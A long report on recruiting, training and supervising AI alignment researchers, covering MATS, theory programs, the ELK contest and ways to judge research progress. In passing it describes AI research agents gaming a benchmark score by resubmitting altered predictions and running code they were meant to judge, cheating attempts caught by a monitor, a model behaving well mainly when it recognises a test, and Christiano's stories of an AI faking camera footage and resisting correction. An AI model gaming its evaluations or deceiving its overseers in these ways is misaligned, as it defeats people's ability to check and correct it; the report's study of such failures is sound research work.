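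The ten-hour task comes from Neel Nanda, who studies models' internal workings. He uses it to choose the people he mentors through MATS. Kidd told Haimes that it was extremely good at finding strong candidates, who come up with original hypotheses in those ten hours. Haimes had worked with one or two MATS alumni who had excellent technical skills but were weak at setting up a hypothesis rigorously and analysing the results, weaknesses that a programming test can miss.

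Most of the 2024 interviewees disagreed with the few who thought that general intelligence or programming scores would also identify good Connectors. The most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. One interviewee suggested that a program looking for Connectors should interview everyone who passed a first screen, and thought this would be cheaper and more accurate than written tests.

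Neither study measured how much expert time these methods take, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose 100 people apply to be Iterators and another 100 to be Connectors. An expert spends six minutes reading each application. All the Iterator applicants also take a programming test marked by computer, and the best 20 have an hour's interview. A programming test is little help in judging Connector applicants, so 50 of them have the interview, and the best 20 then talk to three experts for four hours each.

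| Step | Expert hours, Iterators | Expert hours, Connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 100 applications | 10 | 10 |
| Programming test | 0 | – |
| One-hour interviews | 20 | 50 |
| Conversations with three experts (20 × 3 × 4) | – | 240 |
| Total | 30 | 300 |

On these assumptions, a Connector search takes ten times as much expert time. A lead could cut the total to 120 hours by inviting only five finalists, but this helps only if the earlier steps can pick the right five. Suppose two of the 100 applicants are good and the earlier steps do no better than chance. Twenty finalists then include 0.4 good candidates on average, and five include 0.1. Either way, the experts spend 600 hours in these long conversations for each good finalist.

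A theory group with well-posed problems can keep its costs near the lower figure, because published proofs are good evidence that someone can prove things. Agent foundations is probably closer to the higher one, because a clever proof in another field doesn't show that someone can choose the right definitions in a field without established ones.

### When AI can pass the test

Timed tests have become less useful for a reason unrelated to alignment. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes what happened to a take-home test he wrote for engineers who make Anthropic's models run efficiently. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people took the test, and it worked well. An early candidate who scored far above the others soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the best hires came straight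 from undergraduate degrees with thin CVs.

Then Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human within the time limit. Hume made the problem harder and shortened the test to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in that time. His third version uses puzzles in a tiny, unfamiliar programming language. It still separated strong candidates from the model when he wrote, though much stronger models have come out since. Scores also agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he regretted that the test no longer resembled the job.

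Hume rejected a ban on AI in the test, partly because it would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work, though Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells candidates to complete take-home tests without AI unless told otherwise. Other employers have the same problem. According to Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, a coding tool could solve most of the technical tasks in its two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. A theory group that set a take-home proof would have similar trouble, now that mathematicians give parts of their problems to AI agents.

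By late 2025, employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one interviewee told MATS, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some interviewees found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

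These employers were mostly hiring people to run experiments, but they had come to rely on experts observing candidates over a long period, much as the 2024 interviewees recommended for Connectors. The tenfold difference in the example is therefore more plausible for 2024 than for 2026.

### What a mistake costs

A bad hire uses up salary and, more importantly, the time of a supervisor who could have helped someone else. In the 2025 interviews, supervisors were scarcer than money, and MATS gives this as the reason organizations had become so selective.

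The loss from a bad hire also depends on how soon anyone notices. If a supervisor spends four hours a week with a new Iterator and can see after three months that the experiments are poor, the supervisor has spent about 52 hours on the mistake. If it takes two years to see that a theorist's framework leads nowhere, the figure is about 416 hours. According to yams and colleagues, even inexperienced Iterators could contribute early, whereas Connectors took a long time to do useful work. They warned against judging Connectors by their short-term output. The advice is sensible, but an employer who follows it gives up the earliest warning of a bad hire.

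A bad hire also matters more in a smaller group. One person is a quarter of a four-person theory group but 2% of a safety team of 50.

The opposite mistake is to reject someone who would have done important work. Kidd told Haimes that most of the impact of research comes from a few people. He believes that MATS rarely rejects anyone really good, but a program's staff seldom learn what rejected applicants would have achieved with its help. This mistake probably does more harm when the applicant is a Connector. According to the 2024 account, inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little, while experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field. A lead who hires only people with a proven record avoids most wasted supervision but may reject the person the group most needs.

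### AI agents and the demand for each type

In the 2025 interviews, some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS that AI had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. They were starting to have AI agents build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior engineers, who often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

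Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. In a comment on the study, its author added that the companies were already looking for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. Employers' forecasts deserve some caution, since the 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent pattern.

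Research from 2026 supports the premise that AI can take over much of an Iterator's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the scores to improve its next attempt. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude improved the scores for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities.

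Chen and his colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and the best of the agents' methods did better than theirs. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. But these problems had public benchmarks, so no one had to decide what to measure.

AI is weaker at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict which of two proposals for empirical safety research experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's 92 answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The benchmark contains no theory proposals, and it leaves out pairs on which researchers were unsure or disagreed.

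If this gap lasts, experimental groups will increasingly need people with a kind of judgment that takes weeks to recognise, and they will lose part of their hiring advantage over theory groups.

Employers seem to have moved toward senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open positions at eight safety organizations on June 17, excluding the leading AI companies. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count covers only advertised jobs and has no earlier figures for comparison. In the autumn the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, most of them lead or senior roles or general expressions of interest. The one opening on its alignment team was to lead work on the risks of AI agents.

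There are fewer signs of a shift toward Connectors. In November Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, and did not require a background in machine learning. It said that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing are increasingly the most important skills in AI research. Those skills are close to a Connector's, but the residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline.

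The company also advertised a four-month fellowship for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others. Crawford (2026) shared the advertisement on a blog for legal academics in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, the fellows will mostly test and improve how well Claude reasons in their own disciplines. This work requires conceptual skill, but it isn't alignment theory.

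Demand for Iterators has continued. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows program since early 2025. They work on empirical questions that mentors pitch to them, and Anthropic says it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about their credentials. It has hired over 35% of past fellows full-time, and in autumn 2026 it was recruiting another group to start in January.

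## Giving newcomers a first project and supervising it

A newly hired researcher seldom knows the field well enough to choose a good question, so a mentor usually chooses the first one. For an experiment, the mentor writes down the question, the model and code to start from, a baseline (an existing score to compare new results with) and an end date. It helps if the group will learn something whatever the answer is, because then an unwelcome result doesn't waste the newcomer's time.

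### A ten-week experiment

Suppose a newcomer joins a group that already has the sycophancy test described earlier, with its switching rate of 25%. The mentor asks the newcomer to test whether a one-line warning that the user may be mistaken reduces this rate.

The warning might make the model less likely to change its answer even when the user is right, so the mentor adds a second measure. The model gets 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong without any hint. For each of these, the newcomer writes a version in which the user suggests the right answer, then counts how often the model switches to it.

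| Week | The newcomer's work | What the mentor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the group's code on 50 questions and reads every answer | The code runs, and the newcomer can explain the odd answers |
| 2 | Repeats the full test without the warning | The rate is close to 25% |
| 3 | Writes the versions in which the user is right | A sample of 20 questions |
| 4 | Runs both measures with and without the warning | Four rates |
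| 5 | Reads 100 answers that changed | Whether the automatic grading was right |
| 6 | Decides with the mentor whether to go on | A one-page summary |
| 7–8 | Tries three other wordings and a second model | The same four rates for each |
| 9 | Writes up the results | Each claim against the numbers |
| 10 | Presents the work and stops | Whether a colleague can rerun the code |

Suppose the warning cuts the switches in week 4 from 200 to 120 out of 800, or from 25% to 15%. But the model also accepts fewer good corrections, 90 out of 200 instead of 150. The warning has made the model less responsive to users in general, without helping it tell good suggestions from bad ones.

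With 800 questions in each condition, chance alone can produce a difference of only about four percentage points. So if the switching rate had hardly moved, the group could still have concluded that any effect of this warning was small, and tried a different remedy.

From week 4 on, the newcomer could leave at any time and hand over something usable. Interpretability researchers have published lists of open problems, so even someone without a mentor can find a question of about this size. AI agents can now do much of the first four weeks' work in a day or two. That leaves more time for the reading in week 5 and the decision in week 6, where newcomers most need a mentor's help.

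### The same plan for a theorist

A newcomer who has ten weeks to work on a question from agent foundations, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, would spend the first four reading. They would need some decision theory and probability, as well as the earlier attempts to define a goal.

In week 5 the newcomer proposes that a system has a goal if its behavior makes some outcome much more likely than random behavior would. The mentor points out that a river would then have a goal, because it reaches the sea far more reliably than water moving at random. In week 7 the newcomer adds that the system must still reach the outcome when something blocks its way, but a river flows around boulders, so it still qualifies. In week 9 the newcomer requires the system to choose its actions by predicting their effects. This excludes the river, but now "choose" and "predict" need definitions.

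By the end of week 4, the experimenter has four rates, while the theorist has only finished reading. The theorist also has no baseline, so nobody can tell how much closer the second definition comes than the first. After ten weeks, the theorist has two refuted definitions and an unfinished one. The refutations are worth writing down, but an experienced mentor may have known them already.

Much of the difficulty comes from how open the question is. Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow at Dovetail, a small agent-foundations group, had a narrower task. He extended a published theorem, that general agents must contain a model of their world, to nondeterministic agents and to worlds they can observe only in part. A task like this has most of what the experimenter had, because the published theorem is a baseline, a proof for a special case is a partial result, and a counterexample would be about as informative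 as a proof. But a mentor can set such tasks only where the field already has theorems worth extending, and complexity theory has many more of those than agent foundations.

### What the training programs produce

MATS is the best documented of the programs that give newcomers a first project. Its main research phase lasts ten weeks, and some participants stay for an extension of about four months. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 program and 126 received offers. Of the 1,683 who ticked the empirical track, 107 received offers (6.4%), as did 36 of the 687 who ticked theory (5.2%). Applicants could tick several tracks, so some of those 36 may have run experiments. Still, an interest in theory doesn't seem to have hurt an applicant's chances much.

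Many participants produce something that others can read. Of the 36 participants in the 2024 extension, MATS found that 75% published results as a paper, a forum post or code, and 57% of those got into a conference. Publication rates by cohort in a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 imply that 68 of 106 people, or 64%, had published at least once since the program. The two most recent cohorts had lower rates, 40% and 33%, presumably because papers take time.

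The survey's job figures are harder to use. Its table shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, while the text gives 50–80% or more. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

The ARENA program teaches research engineering for alignment to about 30 people at a time. The Anthropic Fellows program lasts four months and often leads to a job at Anthropic.

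### How much of this is training

A program that admits people who are almost ready for a research job will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Selection accounts for much of MATS's success, as yams and colleagues acknowledge. The skills needed for research usually take years to develop, so they find it more reliable to admit people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

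In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows program. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Programs that discuss what would have happened without them rely on asking their participants. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people with that much commitment might well have found another way into the field.

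In the same survey, MATS asked how much sooner the publication came out. Only 10% said more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got into a program with those who narrowly missed, since application scores can't reliably rank people that close together. The programs already have the scores, and most of the later jobs are public. One program's cohort would often be too small, so several programs would need to pool their data. A commenter who selects participants for another program objected that most of the benefit comes from the top three or so, whom the comparison would leave out. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, in which case the comparison would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places,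 but not whether the program should exist.

Selection is also less precise than the high rejection rates suggest. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Scores on CodeSignal, the programming test, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. But mentors rated only the people who got in, so the test may still help identify the weakest applicants.

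When alumni said how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The last three are mostly about getting a job, and together they came up more than twice as often as skills.

The publication rates therefore show that well-chosen people can finish an empirical project in a few months, but not how much the program improved their skills. This matters when comparing empirical programs with theory programs, because far more people arrive nearly ready to run experiments than to work on agent foundations.

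### Refine and Dovetail

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture started Refine, a paid three-month program in London for people who wanted to do conceptual alignment research. Refine was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, whereas other programs mostly had newcomers work on a mentor's agenda. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* gave lack of feedback as one reason for the program. Even established researchers got little feedback on the field's main forum, and newcomers usually knew nobody they could ask.

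The organizer of Refine, a program with five participants, scored its result as 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though these didn't differ radically from existing approaches, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found an opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Together they had published about 25 forum posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the program.

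The organizer blamed the program's design. He had advertised where alignment researchers already gather, so the applicants were much alike. Each participant also lacked at least one trait that independent work requires, such as the ability to generate ideas or to change their mind after a mistake. He thought the program should have started with an overview of existing research and practice in finding flaws in it. He also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else. Conjecture planned no further cohorts.

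None of Refine's five participants produced a radically new agenda, but a group of five is too small for that to be conclusive. Even if each had a 20% chance, which would be remarkably high, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Refine is better evidence that three months is too short for such an ambitious goal.

Dovetail's first fellowship, advertised in September 2024, paid four people $25 an hour to work on mathematical questions about agents. The organizer received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. The fourth fellow came from an earlier project. After about three months, the fellows had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two setting out ideas they hadn't yet formalized, but no papers.

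The organizer concluded that preparing people for agent foundations takes about three months, as it had in the earlier project. In that time, someone on an empirical project can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run an experiment and analyse it, and often has a coherent paper even if the result is a surprise. The organizer took some of the blame, because other theorists had published comparable results in three months and writing explanations had used up research time.

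The fellows also had less time. They worked about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly six full-time weeks each, whereas a MATS participant works full-time for ten weeks. Dovetail extended the fellowship by several months to see whether the same people would produce more once they knew the subject. Cifuentes joined a later cohort.

### Shorter reading, or no deadline

The Iliad Intensive, a four-week course held in London in 2026, is meant to shorten the reading newcomers do before they start research. Iliad looks mainly for people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and pays participants a $5,000 stipend. About 20 contributors wrote the materials, which Iliad divides into one-day modules with stated prerequisites and learning outcomes. Participants who do well can move on to a three-month fellowship with individual mentors. Taking the course first should leave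 more of the fellowship for research, though someone still has to find a suitable first problem.

AFFINE instead brought 30 people together for a month to think about the foundations of alignment, and asked for no output. Its organizers argue that funders and short programs push newcomers toward problems that already have a framework, because nobody can reliably produce results within months in an unsettled field. They also expect AI to improve fastest at well-specified problems, which would make people who can find the right question more valuable.

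According to AFFINE, the participants at first didn't believe that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. Afterwards they rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. The organizers most wanted people to think freely, and they admit they can't measure that. A funder deciding whether the month had been worth paying for would have little evidence besides that rating.

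Newcomers who are already expert in a relevant theory can start much faster. In 2024 PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, had more senior fellows and more publication-ready work than the year before. One senior fellow, the Toronto mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich, derived new terms in singular learning theory, the mathematics Timaeus uses to study how networks learn. He had an established theory to extend and years of training in how to extend it.

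### What a supervisor has to understand

An experimenter on the ten-week plan has something new to show almost every week, and a manager who isn't an expert in the topic can check much of it. The manager can see whether the baseline came out near 25%, whether a colleague could rerun the code, and whether the claims match the numbers. The manager can also ask the theorist for a written definition and five examples to try it on, but it takes someone who knows the subject to decide whether the river is a fatal objection to the definition or a harmless oddity.

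MATS employs research managers for the part of supervision that doesn't require the mentor. They meet participants regularly, help them plan, track their progress and pass messages to mentors. Participants estimate that this lets them get 18% more done. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, points out that if the estimates are right, a manager with six participants adds about one participant's worth of work (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). He considers that plausible but not obvious. MATS says the job takes more than friendliness, and many research managers have advanced degrees in technical subjects. A group therefore can't make up for a shortage of mentors simply by hiring general managers.

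People other than the supervisor can also do some of the checking. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had its alumni grade participants' research plans and collected audience ratings of their presentations. Graders are easier to find for experimental plans than for theoretical ones, because the same questions about baselines, sample sizes and alternative explanations keep coming up.

Even so, the shortage of supervisors reported in the 2025 interviews affected technical work in general, most of which is empirical. A supervisor has to choose the question, notice when a surprising number is a bug, and decide in week 6 whether to continue. According to MATS, each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people before quality falls. Organizations therefore hire selectively, which leaves fewer places where juniors can learn to supervise others. Some larger organizations had the capacity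 to take on more people but couldn't get permission to hire them.

The number of newcomers has made the shortage of mentors worse. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026, while McAleese counted only about 600 full-time equivalents in all of technical AI safety in 2025. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round, to measure the program's effect more cleanly. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and that mentors, who volunteer their time, are the program's main clients. He added that top mentors only want to work with the best applicants.

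The same shortage is more severe in theory groups. Dovetail's organizer let each fellow pursue a different interest and then couldn't keep up with four technical projects. The organizer also acknowledged producing no research result in three years. AFFINE tried to rely less on mentors by giving participants an app where they could offer to explain topics to each other. AFFINE still listed 19 mentors, some temporary, for 30 participants.

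### Fast feedback on paper

Theorists can sometimes get feedback without waiting months. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes alternating between proposing a training algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject or revise the algorithm. He expected this to be quicker than experiments because it's often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice.

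His first example is an AI that searches for plans and predicts what cameras would show if it carried out each one. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. In the failure he describes, the AI understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the faked video looks better than anything it could really achieve.

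To fix this, one can give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. But the AI may have information that the assistants can't extract, such as what code is running on a computer outside the cameras' view. The AI could then use that computer to fake the video.

A third proposal is to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the videos equally well. Christiano argues against it by imagining an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video off the simulation, without using concepts like "person" or "camera". This story contradicts itself, because a computer can't run a complete simulation of a world that includes that computer. But the proposal still fails, because the same problem arises if the AI uses simpler concepts that are strange to us.

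The exchange about the river follows the same pattern. A mentor who can find counterexamples quickly could have refuted the newcomer's first two definitions in an afternoon. Each proposal and its counterexample also form a partial result that the next person can build on.

The method depends on someone deciding which stories are plausible. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was strong enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he set a low bar and treated a story as plausible until something showed otherwise. But he also said one could probably always have told a story about how iterated amplification, his name for the approach with AI assistants, might fail. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without many big changes. So he was also judging which failures he could probably repair, and a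 newcomer can't learn how to do that from his two-step description. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* similarly criticizes such accounts for leaving out the steps a researcher takes besides proposing solutions and finding counterexamples.

Christiano recognized that the imprecision would put off traditional theorists, who can specify a hard case completely, such as a particular network on which an algorithm runs slowly. He compared alignment to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually defined security exactly. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that appears to work at 25–50%, and thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

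### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited newcomers to try the method on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI knows that a thief has emptied a safe and put a photograph of the full safe in front of the camera. People want to train the AI to answer honestly when they ask whether the safe is full. This is difficult because, whenever people can check the answers, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same ones as an AI that reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

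The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for training strategies that ARC's existing counterexamples couldn't defeat. Entrants had a fixed question, a list of failed attempts to beat and a deadline. The contest was mostly meant to find people to hire, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

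*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of those people a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. One participant with only a rough idea of how deep learning works won a $15,000 prize after spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals. That compares well with the three months Dovetail needed to prepare its fellows.

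The contest didn't solve the problem, and some entrants were never sure how a solution would fit into a wider plan for alignment. ARC had also given them the question, after spending a good deal of effort making it precise. Supervision took a lot of time too, because someone had to look for a flaw in every proposal, and few people could do that well. If each of the 197 proposals took two hours, reviewing them all would take 394 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one of ARC's two researchers.

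ARC's later work on predicting a network's outputs from its structure is easier for an outsider to check. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the standard to meet is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs. A newcomer assigned one network type and one quantity to estimate has a baseline from the first day. A manager who can't follow the derivation can still see whether the new method beats sampling.

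## Telling whether the research is making progress

Three months into a project, a research lead has to decide whether to continue, change or stop it. By then a first experiment has usually produced a measured effect, and a colleague may have repeated it. A theorist is less likely to have a finished proof than a counterexample, a sharper definition or a good reason to give up on an approach. All of these can be progress, but they differ in who can recognise them and how long that takes. The times below are rough estimates.

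| Signal | Who can read it | Time needed | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | A manager who knows basic statistics | An hour | The measure may not track the aim |
| Replication | A colleague with the code | Hours to days | Both runs may share a flawed test |
| Benchmark score | Almost anyone | Minutes | The method may exploit quirks of the test |
| Tool that others use | Almost anyone | Minutes, after months of waiting | People may use it for convenience |
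| Proof | A specialist in that mathematics | Days to weeks | The theorem may not matter |
| Counterexample | Anyone who understands the definition | Minutes to hours | It may be a harmless oddity |
| Sharper definition | A few people who know the problem | Days of discussion | It may fail in a case nobody has tried |
| Abandoned approach | Someone who knows why it looked promising | Days | The researcher may have stopped too early |

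A theorist who abandons an approach may have shown that it can't work, or may only have run out of ideas. The lead can tell the difference only if the theorist writes down what went wrong.

Some theorems are almost as easy to check as an experiment. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns training that rewards a model for good answers but penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and λ the strength of the penalty. The best possible trade-off is a model with probabilities q(y) = p(y)e^(r(y)/λ)/Z, where the constant Z makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

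r(y) = λ log(q(y)/p(y)) + λ log Z.

To find how much reward the training gains, average both sides over the trained model's answers and subtract the average over the starting model's answers. The constant cancels, which leaves

gain = λ [KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The paper uses this result to refute an earlier belief, drawn from experiments, that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. A reader who knows logarithms and averages can check the derivation in a few minutes. Agent foundations has few results like this, because its researchers are still looking for definitions as settled as those of reward and divergence.

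### Eight results or one

The number of results matters as well as how easily the lead can read them. Suppose each output measures a researcher's quality with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1. The average of *n* outputs then has a standard error of 1/√n. After two years, an experimenter who finishes one output each quarter has eight, so the lead can estimate their quality with a standard error of 0.35, compared with 1.0 for a theorist who finishes one output in that time.

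If two researchers differ in true quality by 1, a lead who compares eight outputs from each will rank them wrongly about 2% of the time, compared with 24% for a lead who sees only one output from each. If an experimenter produces an output every three months and a theorist produces one every two years, the lead would need 16 years to judge the theorist as accurately as the experimenter after two years.

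Assuming independent errors makes the experimenter's evidence look more precise than it is. Eight papers that use the same flawed test of sycophancy, for example, will share some of their error. If half the variance of each error is common to all of a researcher's outputs, the standard error becomes √(0.5 + 0.5/n). For eight outputs that is 0.75, which is better than the 1.0 for a single output but much worse than the 0.35 for eight outputs with independent errors. No number of further papers can bring it below 0.71.

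The model also gives every output equal weight. If seven experiments are routine and one changes what everyone works on, their average will look unremarkable, and the lead may not learn for years which one mattered.

The model includes only finished work. Suppose the theorist also writes eight notes over the two years, each containing a definition or a counterexample and twice as noisy as a finished paper. The notes alone give a standard error of 2/√8, or 0.71, and combining them with the theorem lowers it to 0.58. A theory lead can therefore learn a good deal from unfinished work, but only if they find an expert to read it.

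### When people work toward the measure

Once researchers know how the lead judges them, they may change what they do. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. If test practice raises a teacher's pay and other teaching doesn't, a teacher offered a larger bonus will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

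A simple version of their model applies to research. A researcher spends t₁ hours raising a benchmark score and t₂ hours checking whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Each hour earns a reward of b₁ or b₂, and how tired the researcher gets depends on the total, t₁ + t₂. If b₁ is larger than b₂, moving an hour from checking to the benchmark increases the reward without making the researcher more tired, so t₂ falls to zero. To get both kinds of work, the lead has to make the two rewards equal. If the lead can't observe the checking at all, b₂ is zero, and b₁ should often be zero too. The model thus explains why an employer might pay a fixed salary despite having a good measure of output and employees who respond strongly to incentives.

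Alignment groups rarely tie pay to benchmark scores, but promotions and praise can have the same effect. Rewarding scores does less damage when work on one task helps with another, for instance when researchers get an idea for a better method while checking the benchmark.

One remedy is to reward results on one test and measure progress with another. *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* (Neal, 2011) found that tests with nothing at stake measure what students have learned more reliably, because teachers have no reason to coach for them. The equivalent in alignment is a test that the people or AI agents developing a method never see.

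Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, provide a case in which the score rose much more than the thing it stood for. They wanted to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

(method's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

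If a weak model scores 60% and a strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on small models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked for five days and recovered 0.97, which cost about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

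The researchers next tried one of the agents' methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score on new data rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgments was too crude, and one method's failure doesn't show that the others would fail. In tests on mathematics and coding data, the agents' best method worked on both, while another worked only on mathematics.

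The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One was to change a single prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding data, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

Anthropic's later experiment on ten kinds of misbehavior had better results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, and that a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so gains on a benchmark can carry over. But Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and it didn't test whether the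 improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Interpretability and measurable aims

Interpretability is empirical work, but its researchers disagree about how soon a project should show a measurable result. For years, many hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally corresponds to a concept. Researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity from a given number of features.

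Neel Nanda and his colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 they explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had changed course. Their reconstruction error had fallen, but they couldn't say what that meant or how small the error had to be. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The features were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about.

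The team now grounds its projects in "proxy tasks" that researchers can attempt on today's models. Success on one would count as progress toward a longer-term goal. In one task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model admitting to itself that it should lie would score perfectly on a test made of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

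Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show both the danger of relying on a metric and the value of a proxy task. The rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the internal activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly to validate a finding at the end, and is wary of letting them steer the research. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things without a definite goal for a month or two before they found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent this character. They arrived at tasks such as making the model harder to manipulate only after that. A lead who insisted on a signal within two weeks might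 well have stopped them. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to early access to new models and excellent research taste, and doubts that many other researchers can work with so few constraints.

Arb Research estimated that 30–60 full-time equivalents worked on pragmatic interpretability, its heading for this kind of work, in 2025. A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had also moved away from trying to understand networks completely. It now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

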